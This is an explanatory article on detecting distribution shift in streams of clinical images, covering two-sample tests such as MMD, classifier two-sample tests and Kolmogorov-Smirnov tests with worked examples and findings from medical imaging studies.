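# Detecting distribution shift in streams of clinical images with two-sample tests

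## What it means to test a batch of images for change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model receives in use and the data its developers tested it on. In medical imaging, shift has ordinary causes, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, a manufacturer updating its software, a new disease spreading, or a clinic starting to serve a different neighbourhood. Any of these can make a model less accurate, and nobody may notice because the model still produces predictions in the same format. Monitoring for shift means periodically comparing recent images with older ones and deciding whether the two groups still look alike.

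A hospital might run a chest X-ray classifier, an AI model that reads each image and outputs a probability for each of several findings, such as pneumonia. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied such a classifier on 239,235 radiographs from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The hospital may not be able to rely on the obvious check, comparing the model's predictions with the correct diagnoses, because a diagnosis can take weeks or months to emerge and paying experts to label images every month may cost more than the hospital can afford.

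The cheaper substitutes can also fail. Software can extract labels from radiologists' written reports, but a change in the patients may also change the language of the reports, so the labels and the model can become unreliable at the same time. Hand-labelling a small sample works only while the sample matches the patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that labels 90 men and 10 women each month because its patients are 90% male. If the patients become 90% female and the hospital keeps the same sampling plan, the measured performance will hardly change, even if the model does much worse on women.

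Someone has to judge from the images, without labels, whether this month's still resemble those used to validate the model. Images can shift even when a model had good results before deployment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography AI, which researchers first evaluated on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When they then ran it on live cases at 12 sites, they found a distribution shift and had to reset the model's decision threshold.

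### The vocabulary of the test

The reference set consists of the images on which the model's performance is known. The batch consists of the recent images being compared with it, such as all chest X-rays from the last 30 days. A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for judging whether two groups of data could have come from the same distribution, meaning that a given kind of image is as likely to appear in one group as in the other. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the starting assumption, or null hypothesis, as P₁(X) = P₂(X), where X is an image and P₁ and P₂ are the distributions behind the reference set and the batch. The alternative is that the two distributions differ. A test reduces the comparison to one number that grows as the groups diverge, and several formulas for that number are in use.

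Two groups of images never match exactly, even when nothing has changed, so the hospital needs to know how much difference chance alone would produce. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose the classifier flags pneumonia in 10% of a very large reference set, and this month it flags 30 images out of 200. With no change, the hospital would expect about 20. Chance alone would produce a count at least 10 above or below 20 in about 2.5% of such batches, so the p-value is about 0.025.

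The hospital chooses a significance level in advance, usually 0.05, and raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below it. This level sets the false alarm rate, which is the probability of an alarm when there is no shift. At 0.05, up to one unchanged batch in twenty will trigger an alarm. Power, also called the detection rate, is the probability of an alarm when there is a shift. If the true share of flagged images has risen from 10% to 15%, a batch of 200 triggers an alarm about 61% of the time. A batch of 50 does so only about 21% of the time, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of stability when the batch is small.

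A p-value is not the probability that nothing has changed, and it does not measure the size of a change. With enough images, even a trivial difference will produce a tiny p-value. As an example of p-values in practice, *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* reports a test on chest radiographs that gave a p-value of 0.41 with no drift and below 0.001 when the images came from a different equipment manufacturer.

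Measuring a test's power requires knowing in advance whether the data have shifted. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of the retina. They repeatedly took two samples that differed in a chosen way and counted how often each test detected a shift. To measure the false alarm rate, they took both samples from the same source.

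The choice of reference set affects which changes a test detects. In their study of the pandemic, Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, and moved both periods forward through the calendar. They left 30 days between the two periods, partly to keep the same patients from appearing in both. A moving reference is good at detecting sudden change, but gradual change could pass without any single comparison looking unusual. The hospital in the example wants to know whether its images still resemble the validated ones, so it needs a fixed reference set, even though harmless differences from that set will accumulate over the years.

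### Four kinds of shift

An alarm from a two-sample test does not show what caused it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sorted the possible causes by which part of the process that produces images and labels has changed. Four kinds of cause matter most for monitoring.

An acquisition shift is a change in how a clinic makes its images, such as a new scanner, setting or software version, and it can happen even when the patients are the same. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (2023) reports that a software upgrade on mammography equipment in British breast screening roughly tripled the share of women whom a commercial AI would have recalled for further tests. Staff may have little chance of spotting such a change. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues,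 2026) describes an upgrade of this sort whose effect on sharpness was hardly visible to the human eye. The audit covered 498 British systems and found seven models of machine in use, with between two and seven versions of the workstation software in use on each model.

Differences between machines can be just as large. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. Its median suspicion score, on a scale up to 100, was 10 for images from a Siemens device and 3 for images from a Philips device. At the same cut-off, the AI flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images and 5.0% of the Philips images, and it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips device. A clinic that replaced the Siemens device with the Philips one would probably lose most of its flags even if its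 patients did not change.

A prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is among the patients who come for imaging. Diseased patients' images look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them. If Y is the correct label, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y), the distribution of images among patients with a given label, stays the same. An outbreak can cause a prevalence shift at a single hospital. Prevalence can also differ widely between sites. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 27 of 103 cases were malignant at one American university, 36 of 78 at another, and 447 of 449 in a third collection. Because diseased tissue tends to look different, a prevalence shift also changes the overall mix of images, so a test can detect it without labels.

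In a subgroup shift, the mix of patients or image types changes, but each image still looks familiar. For example, a model validated across a whole state might end up serving mostly one community, where it could perform worse. Koch and colleagues found that their model's sensitivity to diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral (the share of such cases it caught) ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups.

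Concept shift is a change in the relation between images and their correct labels. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, give the example of patchy ground-glass opacity, a hazy grey pattern on a chest X-ray. A radiologist might have correctly labelled this pattern as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Pure concept shift leaves P(X), the distribution of images, unchanged, so comparing images cannot reveal it, however large the batch.

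Real events often involve more than one kind of shift. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men, then used in a clinic with ordinary scanners and older patients, so that image quality and anatomy change together. The names for these shifts also vary. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) groups acquisition and subgroup shifts as "covariate shift", and many authors call prevalence shift "label shift".

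### Why checking images one at a time is not enough

Much research deals with unfamiliar inputs one at a time. An out-of-distribution detector scores each incoming image by how much it differs from the validated data, so staff can set aside outliers such as a knee image in the chest X-ray queue or a badly corrupted file. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that an outlier is a reason to distrust one prediction from a model that otherwise still works, whereas a distribution shift may be a reason to retrain the model or take it out of service.

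These detectors miss subgroup shifts. For example, an eye clinic might start sending only low-quality but acceptable photographs. Koch and colleagues simulated this case with retinal images that human graders had rated "adequate", "good" or "excellent". Adequate images made up 40% of their test data, so a single one is not unusual. But if each image had a 40% chance of being adequate, the probability of twenty in a row would be about 1 in 90 million. Detecting the shift therefore requires looking at the proportions in a batch of images. The shift is worth detecting because the model assigned the correct disease grade to 84% of adequate images and 89% of excellent ones.

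In an earlier experiment, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) measured this blind spot in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They tested ODIN, a widely used detector that relies on how confident a classifier is in its prediction, on images of handwritten digits. They set it to accept 95% of familiar images, so it would flag 5% of them even without a shift. When they trained the classifier on every digit except 5 and then presented fives, ODIN flagged 80% of them. When they trained the classifier on all ten digits and again presented only fives, ODIN flagged 4%, no better than chance, although the mix of digits had changed drastically. Digits are a toy problem, but the reason for the failure applies to any kind of image.

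A hospital could instead track known attributes such as age, sex or scanner model, and probably should where it has the records. But the attribute that matters may be one that nobody records. Many clinics, for example, do not routinely grade image quality. A two-sample test compares the images themselves, so it does not need a list of attributes. It does not replace checking each image, because one unreadable scan among a thousand will barely affect a comparison of groups but can still lead to a confident wrong answer for one patient.

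### Ranking patients and giving accurate probabilities

Two performance measures reported together in this literature can lead to different conclusions about whether a shift has done harm.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than random scoring.

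The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

If a model gives an ill patient a probability of 0.8 and a healthy patient 0.2, its AUROC is 1 and its Brier score is 0.04. If a shift then halves both predictions, to 0.4 and 0.1, the AUROC remains 1 because the ill patient still ranks first, but the Brier score rises to 0.185. A clinic that acts on any probability above 0.5 would now send the ill patient home.

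Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the models' ranking of patients held steady while their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates. They explain that a model from a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis may underestimate the risk at a hospital where 20% do, even if it still ranks the patients correctly. Because AUROC measures only ranking, anyone who tracked it alone would consider such a shift harmless.

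### What the hospital needs to know before relying on a test

Roschewitz and colleagues found that the test is better at detecting a change in prevalence when it compares the model's predictions, and better at detecting a change of scanner when it compares numerical summaries of the images.

Larger batches give the test more power to detect a shift but take longer to collect. Kore and colleagues note that a large radiology provider may collect 4,000 chest X-rays in a few days, but a small one may need months, by which time an alarm may come too late to help.

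Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a detected shift does not by itself show how it affects the model. An alarm therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is making more errors. A new scanner may change every image without making the diagnoses worse, while a modest change in the mix of patients may increase the share for whom the model is least reliable.

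## How the tests turn images into a decision

At the 512 by 512 resolution Koch and colleagues used, a retinal photograph has 262,144 pixels. A two-sample test could compare the pixel values directly, but researchers usually first reduce each image to a few dozen or a few thousand numbers, called features. The program that computes the features, usually a neural network, is called an encoder. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many combinations of a reduction method and a test, and much of the later work on medical images follows its approach of reducing images before testing them.

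### Why tests rarely compare raw pixels

Many tests that handle a lot of values at once rely on distances between images, which become less informative as the number of values grows. Suppose each image consists of d independent, normally distributed values, each with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two images then averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). Now suppose a new scanner raises one of the values by 1 in every new image. The average squared distance between an old image and a new one is then 1 higher than between two old images. With 32 values, the average rises from 64 to 65, and the standard deviation is about 16. With 262,144 values, the average rises from 524,288 to 524,289, and the standard deviation is about 1,448. A test averages over many pairs, so it can still detect the difference, but it needs far more images. The problem is milder for real images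 because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) is about this loss of power. However, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) includes an example in which the test improved with added dimensions. Power can rise if every added dimension carries part of the difference, but it falls if the added dimensions carry only noise. A new scanner may alter every pixel, while a rise in the share of patients with a small lesion alters few pixels in few images.

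Pixel values also change for reasons that are irrelevant to monitoring. If a patient stands slightly further to the left, thousands of pixel values change, but a good encoder produces nearly the same features.

Reducing images to features loses information. Many different images share the same features, so the distribution of images can change while the distribution of features stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they are very rare when nobody is trying to fool the test.

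### Ways to shorten an image

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies most and describes each image by its position along the first few of them. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 components, which captured about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The method takes little computation and needs no labels, but it discards the other 20% of the variance, so the test cannot detect a change confined to that part.

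An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. One compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts both to minimise the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, so the list must keep what matters most for the image's appearance. After training, the test uses only the compressing network.

The monitored model's own outputs are a still shorter summary of each image. A model that sorts retinal photographs into five grades of disease turns each one into five probabilities. An output-based test compares these probabilities, and many papers call it black box shift detection because it needs no access to the model's internals. The test is well justified when only the prevalence of disease changes. Suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are ill, it flags 17% of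 all images, and if 20% are ill, it flags 24%. Any change in prevalence changes the share of flagged images, unless the model flags ill and healthy patients at the same rate and so cannot tell them apart. Lipton, Wang and Smola had made this argument for any number of classes, and Rabanser and colleagues built on it. The argument does not extend to a new scanner, which may change the images without changing the predictions.

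A feature-based test uses a longer list of numbers, called features, from inside a network. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, computes 2,048 of them just before its final layer, and removing that layer turns the classifier into an encoder. An encoder trained with labels is supervised, and its features emphasise whatever helped the network assign those labels. The labels may be diagnoses or the everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

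A self-supervised encoder learns from images alone, without diagnoses, so its features can retain details that a diagnostic model doesn't need, such as traces of the scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues trained theirs with SimCLR, which makes two randomly altered copies of each image and adjusts the network until the copies have similar features to each other and different features from other images. They also tried RETFound, a public model for retinal images whose developers trained it to fill in hidden patches. The choice of encoder strongly affects which shifts a test detects.

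The hospital should fit any reduction on images that it will not use in the comparison. A network can produce slightly different features for images it has memorised. If the reference set contained those images, the test could raise an alarm for every batch, shifted or not. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by fitting their reductions on one set of images and comparing two other sets.

### What *Failing Loudly* found

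Rabanser and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered one of the two samples in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating and zooming the images, and removing part of one class. They counted how often each combination of reduction and test detected the change, with batches of 10 to 10,000 images and a significance level of 0.05.

Running a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (explained below) on the model's output probability for each class worked best overall. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 65% with 500 and 79% with 10,000. The same tests on raw pixels detected 36%, 47% and 72%. A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart detected only 21% with 100 images but 67% with 10,000. Maximum mean discrepancy, the subject of the next part, worked best on features from an untrained autoencoder with random weights. It detected 43% of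 shifts with 100 images, against 28% on raw pixels.

The researchers were surprised that many separate tests on single numbers did about as well as one test on all the numbers together, and that the model's outputs worked for many shifts other than changes in prevalence. The second result is useful in practice because a hospital that already runs a classifier would need no second network to monitor it. But the images were tiny and the changes mostly artificial. The researchers also repeated each setting only five times, so small differences between methods mean little. On medical images, the methods have ranked differently depending on the kind of shift and the number of images.

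### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions, and the test that Gretton and colleagues built on it compares whole lists of features at once. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

Here x and y are the feature lists of two images, and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. Identical features have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The width σ determines how quickly it falls.

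If nothing has changed, an old image and a new one should be as similar, on average, as two old images or two new ones. MMD measures the departure from this. For r reference images x and b batch images y, the unbiased estimate of its square is:

MMD² = [1 / (r(r − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (b(b − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / (rb)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The formula adds the average similarity within the reference set to the average similarity within the batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. It omits each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would inflate the result. "Unbiased" means the estimate is right on average over repeated samples, so when the true value is zero, the estimate falls below zero in some samples and above it in others.

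Suppose the encoder gives each image a single number. The reference images have the values 0 and 1, the new images have 2 and 3, and σ is 1, so the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). The two reference images have a similarity of 0.607, and so do the two new ones. The four pairs of a reference image and a new image have similarities of 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The statistic is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

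Some papers use a simpler formula when the two groups are equally large. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes that this version omits the similarity between each old image and the new image in the same position, so the result depends on the order of the images. In the example it gives 0.60, or 0.94 if the order of the new images is reversed. The difference is very small in large samples. A hospital comparing a small batch with a large reference set needs the full formula because the groups differ in size.

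The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean in one group and its mean in the other, across all functions of the features that satisfy a certain limit on size and smoothness. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This guarantee applies to the features, not to the images they were computed from, and a test on a batch of a given size may still miss the difference.

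Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test can reliably detect every possible difference from a fixed number of samples. In a hospital version of their argument, a faulty system stops using images from new patients and fills each batch with 100 images drawn at random, with replacement, from an archive of 10,000. About 61% of these batches contain no repeated image. No test could distinguish those batches from 100 images of new patients from the same population as the archive, even though the source of the images has changed completely. Any given test detects some kinds of difference better than others.

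### Choosing the width

In the example, increasing the width from 1 to 100 would make all four images look almost identical and reduce the statistic from 0.77 to 0.00035. A width close to zero would make every image look unlike every other and also bring the statistic close to zero. As a compromise between these extremes, Gretton and colleagues set the width σ to the median distance between all pairs of images in the two groups combined. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have pairwise distances of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the median rule gives a width of 1.5 and a statistic of 0.72.

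The rule for setting the kernel width is a heuristic, and it can give a poor width. Two chest X-rays of different patients may lie far apart in feature space, while a change of scanner moves every image only a little. A width suited to the differences between patients could then make the scanner change hard to detect.

Papers that cite the rule do not all apply it the same way. *Failing Loudly* prints a formula that divides the squared distance by the median distance, rather than by twice the square of the median distance. If the median distance is 9, two images at that distance have a similarity of 0.61 under the usual formula and about 0.0001 under the printed one. Reproducing a published result therefore requires checking the code as well as the text.

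### The permutation test

To get a p-value for the statistic of 0.77, the hospital needs to know what values would arise by chance. These depend on the kernel and on how the images vary, so the hospital can't look them up in a general table and instead uses a permutation test to estimate them from the images. If nothing has changed, the labels "reference" and "new" are arbitrary, and any other split of the same images into groups of those sizes was equally likely. The software therefore repeatedly shuffles the pooled images, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic of at least 0.77.

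With four images, only three distinct splits exist:

| One group | Other group | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.77 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 3 | −0.64 |
| 0, 3 | 1, 2 | −0.12 |

The real split has the largest statistic of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. With only three splits, it can't be lower, however far apart the two groups are. With three images in each group, the minimum is 2/20, or 0.10. With four, there are 70 ways to choose four images out of eight, and each split appears twice with the groups swapped, so the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.029. Two groups of equal size therefore need at least four images each for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

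With 2,000 reference images and 200 new ones, the number of possible splits has about 290 digits, so the software draws perhaps 1,000 of them at random. It computes the similarity of each pair of images only once, because a new split changes only which pairs count as within a group and which as between groups.

Shuffling is valid only if the images are interchangeable when nothing has changed, and related images are not. In the mammography data that Roschewitz and colleagues used, each exam has four similar images of the same woman, which arrive together in a real batch. Shuffling single images would split exams across the two groups, making the groups more alike than two real, unchanged batches would be. Ordinary variation between batches would then look significant, causing more false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore shuffled whole exams.

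### Making MMD faster

The 2,200 images in the last example form about 2.4 million pairs, and doubling the number of images roughly quadruples that. This is manageable for short feature lists, but Rabanser and colleagues stopped running MMD above 1,000 new images because of the computation required. Gretton and colleagues proposed a version that uses each image in only one small comparison. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of images, and it can process a stream without storing it, but it loses power because it ignores most of the pairs. As a compromise, *B-tests* (2013) proposes dividing the images into blocks, computing MMD within each block and averaging the results. Even moderate block sizes can give much more power than the fastest version.

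Random Fourier features are another shortcut. The Gaussian kernel equals the average of cos(w · (x − y)) over random vectors w drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ. The software can draw 500 such vectors once and replace each image's features x with the 1,000 numbers cos(w · x) and sin(w · x). The squared distance between the two groups' averages of these numbers, divided by 500, approximates MMD² without comparing pairs of images. This estimate is slightly too large because it includes each image's similarity to itself, but the shuffled groups have the same excess. A hospital that tests a few hundred images a week has little need for these shortcuts.

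### Learned kernels

A Gaussian kernel treats a given distance the same everywhere. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, show this weakness with artificial data in nine clusters. Each cluster has the same centre in both groups but a different shape, and the difference in shape varies from cluster to cluster. No single kernel width suits all nine, so an ordinary MMD test needs many samples to detect the difference between the groups.

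Their remedy is a deep kernel, which measures similarity partly through a neural network φ:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

Here x and y are images, κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw images. The number ε, between 0 and 1, keeps some weight on the raw images, so that a difference between them still registers even if a badly trained network's features miss it. Training adjusts the network, the kernel widths and ε to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, because in large samples this ratio largely determines the test's power.

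A kernel chosen to separate two particular groups will separate them to some extent even if they differ only by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore split each group in two, trained the kernel on the first parts, and ran the permutation test on the second parts, where the chance differences from the training data do not recur.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection that other researchers assembled to resemble CIFAR-10's test images as closely as possible. After training on 1,000 images from each, the deep kernel detected a difference in 74% of trials. A Gaussian kernel with a tuned width did so in 32%.

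Koch, Schürch and colleagues later applied deep kernels to retinal images in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) and got weaker results than with a classifier. This may be partly because they trained the kernel to maximise MMD alone. They had found no benefit in dividing by the standard deviation, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it helped. The deep kernel test also used so much memory that Koch and colleagues had to shrink the images from 512 to 96 pixels a side. But the classifier still did better in most cases when they ran it on the small images too, so resolution was not the main reason for the weaker results.

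### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) trains a classifier to tell reference images from new ones. If both groups come from the same distribution, the classifier will do no better than chance on images it has not seen. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) worked out the properties of this older idea for modern classifiers in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*.

The hospital takes equal numbers of reference and new images, labels the reference images 0 and the new ones 1, shuffles them and sets some aside. It trains the classifier on the rest and measures its accuracy on the held-out images. If there is no shift and the n held-out images are split equally between the two groups, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). This makes a permutation test unnecessary when n is large.

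Suppose the batch has 200 images and the hospital trains the classifier on 100 of them, along with 100 reference images. That leaves 100 of each for the test, so n is 200 and the standard deviation is about 0.035. At a significance level of 0.05, the hospital raises an alarm if the accuracy exceeds 55.8%. The test is one-sided because an accuracy below one half is not evidence of a shift.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε and the significance level is α, the power is approximately:

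Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would trigger an alarm 89% of the time, and one with 55% would do so 41% of the time.

Images used to train the classifier cannot be used in the test. If the hospital trained on 150 new images and tested on 50, the power at 60% accuracy would fall from 89% to 64%. The extra training would have to make the classifier noticeably more accurate to compensate. Flexible classifiers can find subtler differences but need more training images, so there may be no good way to divide a small batch.

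Accuracy can also mislead when the two groups differ in size. If the held-out set had 2,000 reference images and 100 new ones, a classifier that always answered "reference" would be right 95% of the time without having learned anything. The hospital can discard reference images until the groups match, or it can use a different statistic. Koch, Schürch and colleagues compared the classifier's average raw score for each group, before conversion to a probability, and obtained the p-value by permutation. Raw scores also distinguish a confident correct answer from a lucky guess, which accuracy counts as the same.

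Liu and colleagues proved that the accuracy-based test is almost a special case of MMD. If the kernel equals 1/4 when the classifier assigns both images to one chosen group, such as "reference", and 0 otherwise, then MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and one half. Both tests compare the average of some function across the two groups. In a C2ST the function comes from training, while in an ordinary MMD test the kernel and the held-out images determine it.

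The main drawback of C2ST for monitoring is that the hospital has to train a new classifier for every batch. A classifier trained last month has learned to recognise last month's difference, so reusing it on this month's images would not cause extra false alarms but could easily miss a new kind of shift. A hospital that tests a sliding window every day would train 365 networks a year. Roschewitz and colleagues considered this highly impractical and left C2ST out of their comparison, along with deep kernels, which have the same problem. A hospital that tests monthly would need only twelve networks a year. Training each one on a few hundred images takes much less computing time than it once did, and the loss of those images to training may matter more than the time.

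In return, the result is easy to interpret. The classifier's accuracy, say 70%, indicates how distinguishable the two groups are, which a p-value does not. The classifier also ranks the images by how confidently it labels them new, so staff can look at the top-ranked ones and perhaps see what has changed.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the values of a single variable in two samples, here the reference images and the new images. For each value z, it computes the share of each sample at or below z. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares over all z. If the reference values are 0 and 1 and the new values are 2 and 3, D is 1, the largest gap possible, because all of the reference values and none of the new values are at or below 1.

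When nothing has changed and the number varies continuously, the distribution of D depends only on the sizes of the two groups, so a standard formula gives the p-value without shuffling. For r reference images and b new ones, the test raises an alarm at a significance level of 0.05 when D exceeds about 1.36 × √((r + b)/(rb)). With 2,000 reference images and 200 new ones, the threshold is a gap of about 10.1 percentage points.

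An image has many features, so the software runs a separate test on each feature or on each of the model's outputs. If it ran 32 independent tests at a significance level of 0.05, at least one would raise a false alarm in 81% of unchanged batches. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 32 tests raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less, however the features are related.

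The stricter threshold reduces power. With 32 tests, the gap in at least one feature has to exceed 14.0 percentage points instead of 10.1. For a gap of 10.1 points to be significant, the hospital would need a batch of about 430 images instead of 200. The required gap grows slowly with the number of tests, though, and is only 17.6 points even with all 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

The Bonferroni correction is least useful when a model's outputs carry the same information. In a pneumonia model with one output for "yes" and one for "no", the two probabilities add up to 1, so their Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests always give the same result. Halving the significance level then makes shifts harder to detect without any benefit. The probabilities for five disease grades also add up to 1, but they are less redundant. Koch and colleagues attribute part of these tests' weaker performance on their retinal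 images to the Bonferroni correction.

Separate tests are also weak when a shift changes many features slightly, because each feature's p-value may stay above the threshold. They do better when one feature changes a lot. Rabanser and colleagues applied them to the sixes in MNIST, comparing the training and test images at each of 784 pixels. A p-value of 0.00000000027 fell well below the corrected threshold of about 0.00006. The two sets were supposedly a random split, but the sixes in them differed slightly in slant and shape.

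Testing each feature separately cannot detect a change that affects only how the features relate to each other, at any sample size. Suppose each image has two features. In the reference set, both are 0 in half the images and both are 1 in the other half. In the new batches, the two features are always opposite. Each feature is still 0 in half the images and 1 in the other half, so both Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detect no change, although no new image has the same pair of values as any reference image. MMD would detect this easily because it compares the features together.

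Roschewitz and colleagues combine the methods. They reduce the encoder's features to 32 principal components, run one MMD test on them, and run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the monitored model's outputs. For a two-class model this gives three p-values, and the system reports a shift if any is below 0.05/3. Dividing by three corrects for running three tests on one batch, but not for repeating the whole procedure every day.

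The tests differ in what the hospital has to train and how much work each batch requires.

| Test | Training data | Labels | Computation for each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on features | None beyond the encoder's own training images | None with a self-supervised encoder | Compare all pairs of images, then shuffle |
| MMD with a deep kernel | Part of the reference set and part of every batch | Only "reference" or "new" | Train a network, then compare all pairs of held-out images and shuffle |
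| C2ST | Part of the reference set and part of every batch | Only "reference" or "new" | Train a network, then score the held-out images |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on features | None beyond the encoder's own training images | None with a self-supervised encoder | Sort one list of numbers for each feature |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on outputs | None beyond the monitored model's own training images | Those used to train the monitored model | Sort one list of numbers for each output |

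## The view that any detected shift should be investigated

Whichever test it uses, a hospital must decide what to do when the p-value falls below the significance level. Koch et al. and Kore et al. favour investigating any significant difference between the batch and the reference set, without requiring evidence that the difference is large or that the model is making more errors.

### Why a changed population matters before anyone sees errors

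Koch and colleagues explain that a medical AI product is "safe" if the benefits of using it outweigh the risks from its wrong predictions. To weigh the two, the manufacturer must know how often the product is wrong, which it learns from a validation study on patients who should resemble those the product will serve. If the product then serves different patients, its error rate may be higher, lower or the same, but it has not been measured. Koch and colleagues conclude that a shift at the very least invalidates the original performance claims, even if it turns out to be harmless.

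Their own model for grading diabetic eye disease shows how much performance can depend on the patient population. They built it to study shift detection and do not consider it fit for clinical use. It caught 66% of the cases serious enough for referral in the full test set, but only 54% among White patients, who supplied 11% of the images. If a clinic that relied on the 66% figure came to serve only White patients, the model would miss 46 of every 100 such cases instead of the expected 34, and the manufacturer might not accept the higher rate. The drop would not show up in the model's accuracy across all five disease grades, which is higher for White patients (90%) than for the full test set (87%).

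How serious a change looks is a poor guide to its effects, so it is not enough to investigate only the changes that look serious. The software upgrade in British breast screening could easily have passed for routine maintenance, yet it roughly tripled the share of women whom the AI would have recalled.

New diseases are another reason to monitor the images themselves. A chest X-ray model can report only the findings on its list, and Kore and colleagues warn that a model sorting X-rays into normal and abnormal might classify an unfamiliar disease as normal. An audit that checks only the listed findings would miss this error. A change in the images could be the first sign that the list is out of date.

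### What an alarm adds to the labels a hospital has

Kore and colleagues consider monitoring a model's performance essential and propose shift detection as an addition. They describe several situations a hospital might face, and the value of an alarm depends on how soon the correct labels arrive and how much the hospital can trust them.

If diagnoses take weeks to emerge, or experts are too expensive to use every month, a hospital can use alarms to decide when to pay for a new evaluation. Suppose it tests one batch a month at a significance level of 0.05 and labels a batch only after an alarm. If nothing changes, it will label about three batches in five years, on average, instead of 60. However, a pure concept shift leaves the images unchanged and triggers no alarm, so a hospital that does no routine labelling could miss it for years.

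Labels may also become scarcer. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider what would happen if AI reported normal X-rays without a radiologist, which British law currently forbids. Hospitals would lose discrepancy audits, a standard quality check on radiologists' reports, for the images no radiologist had read.

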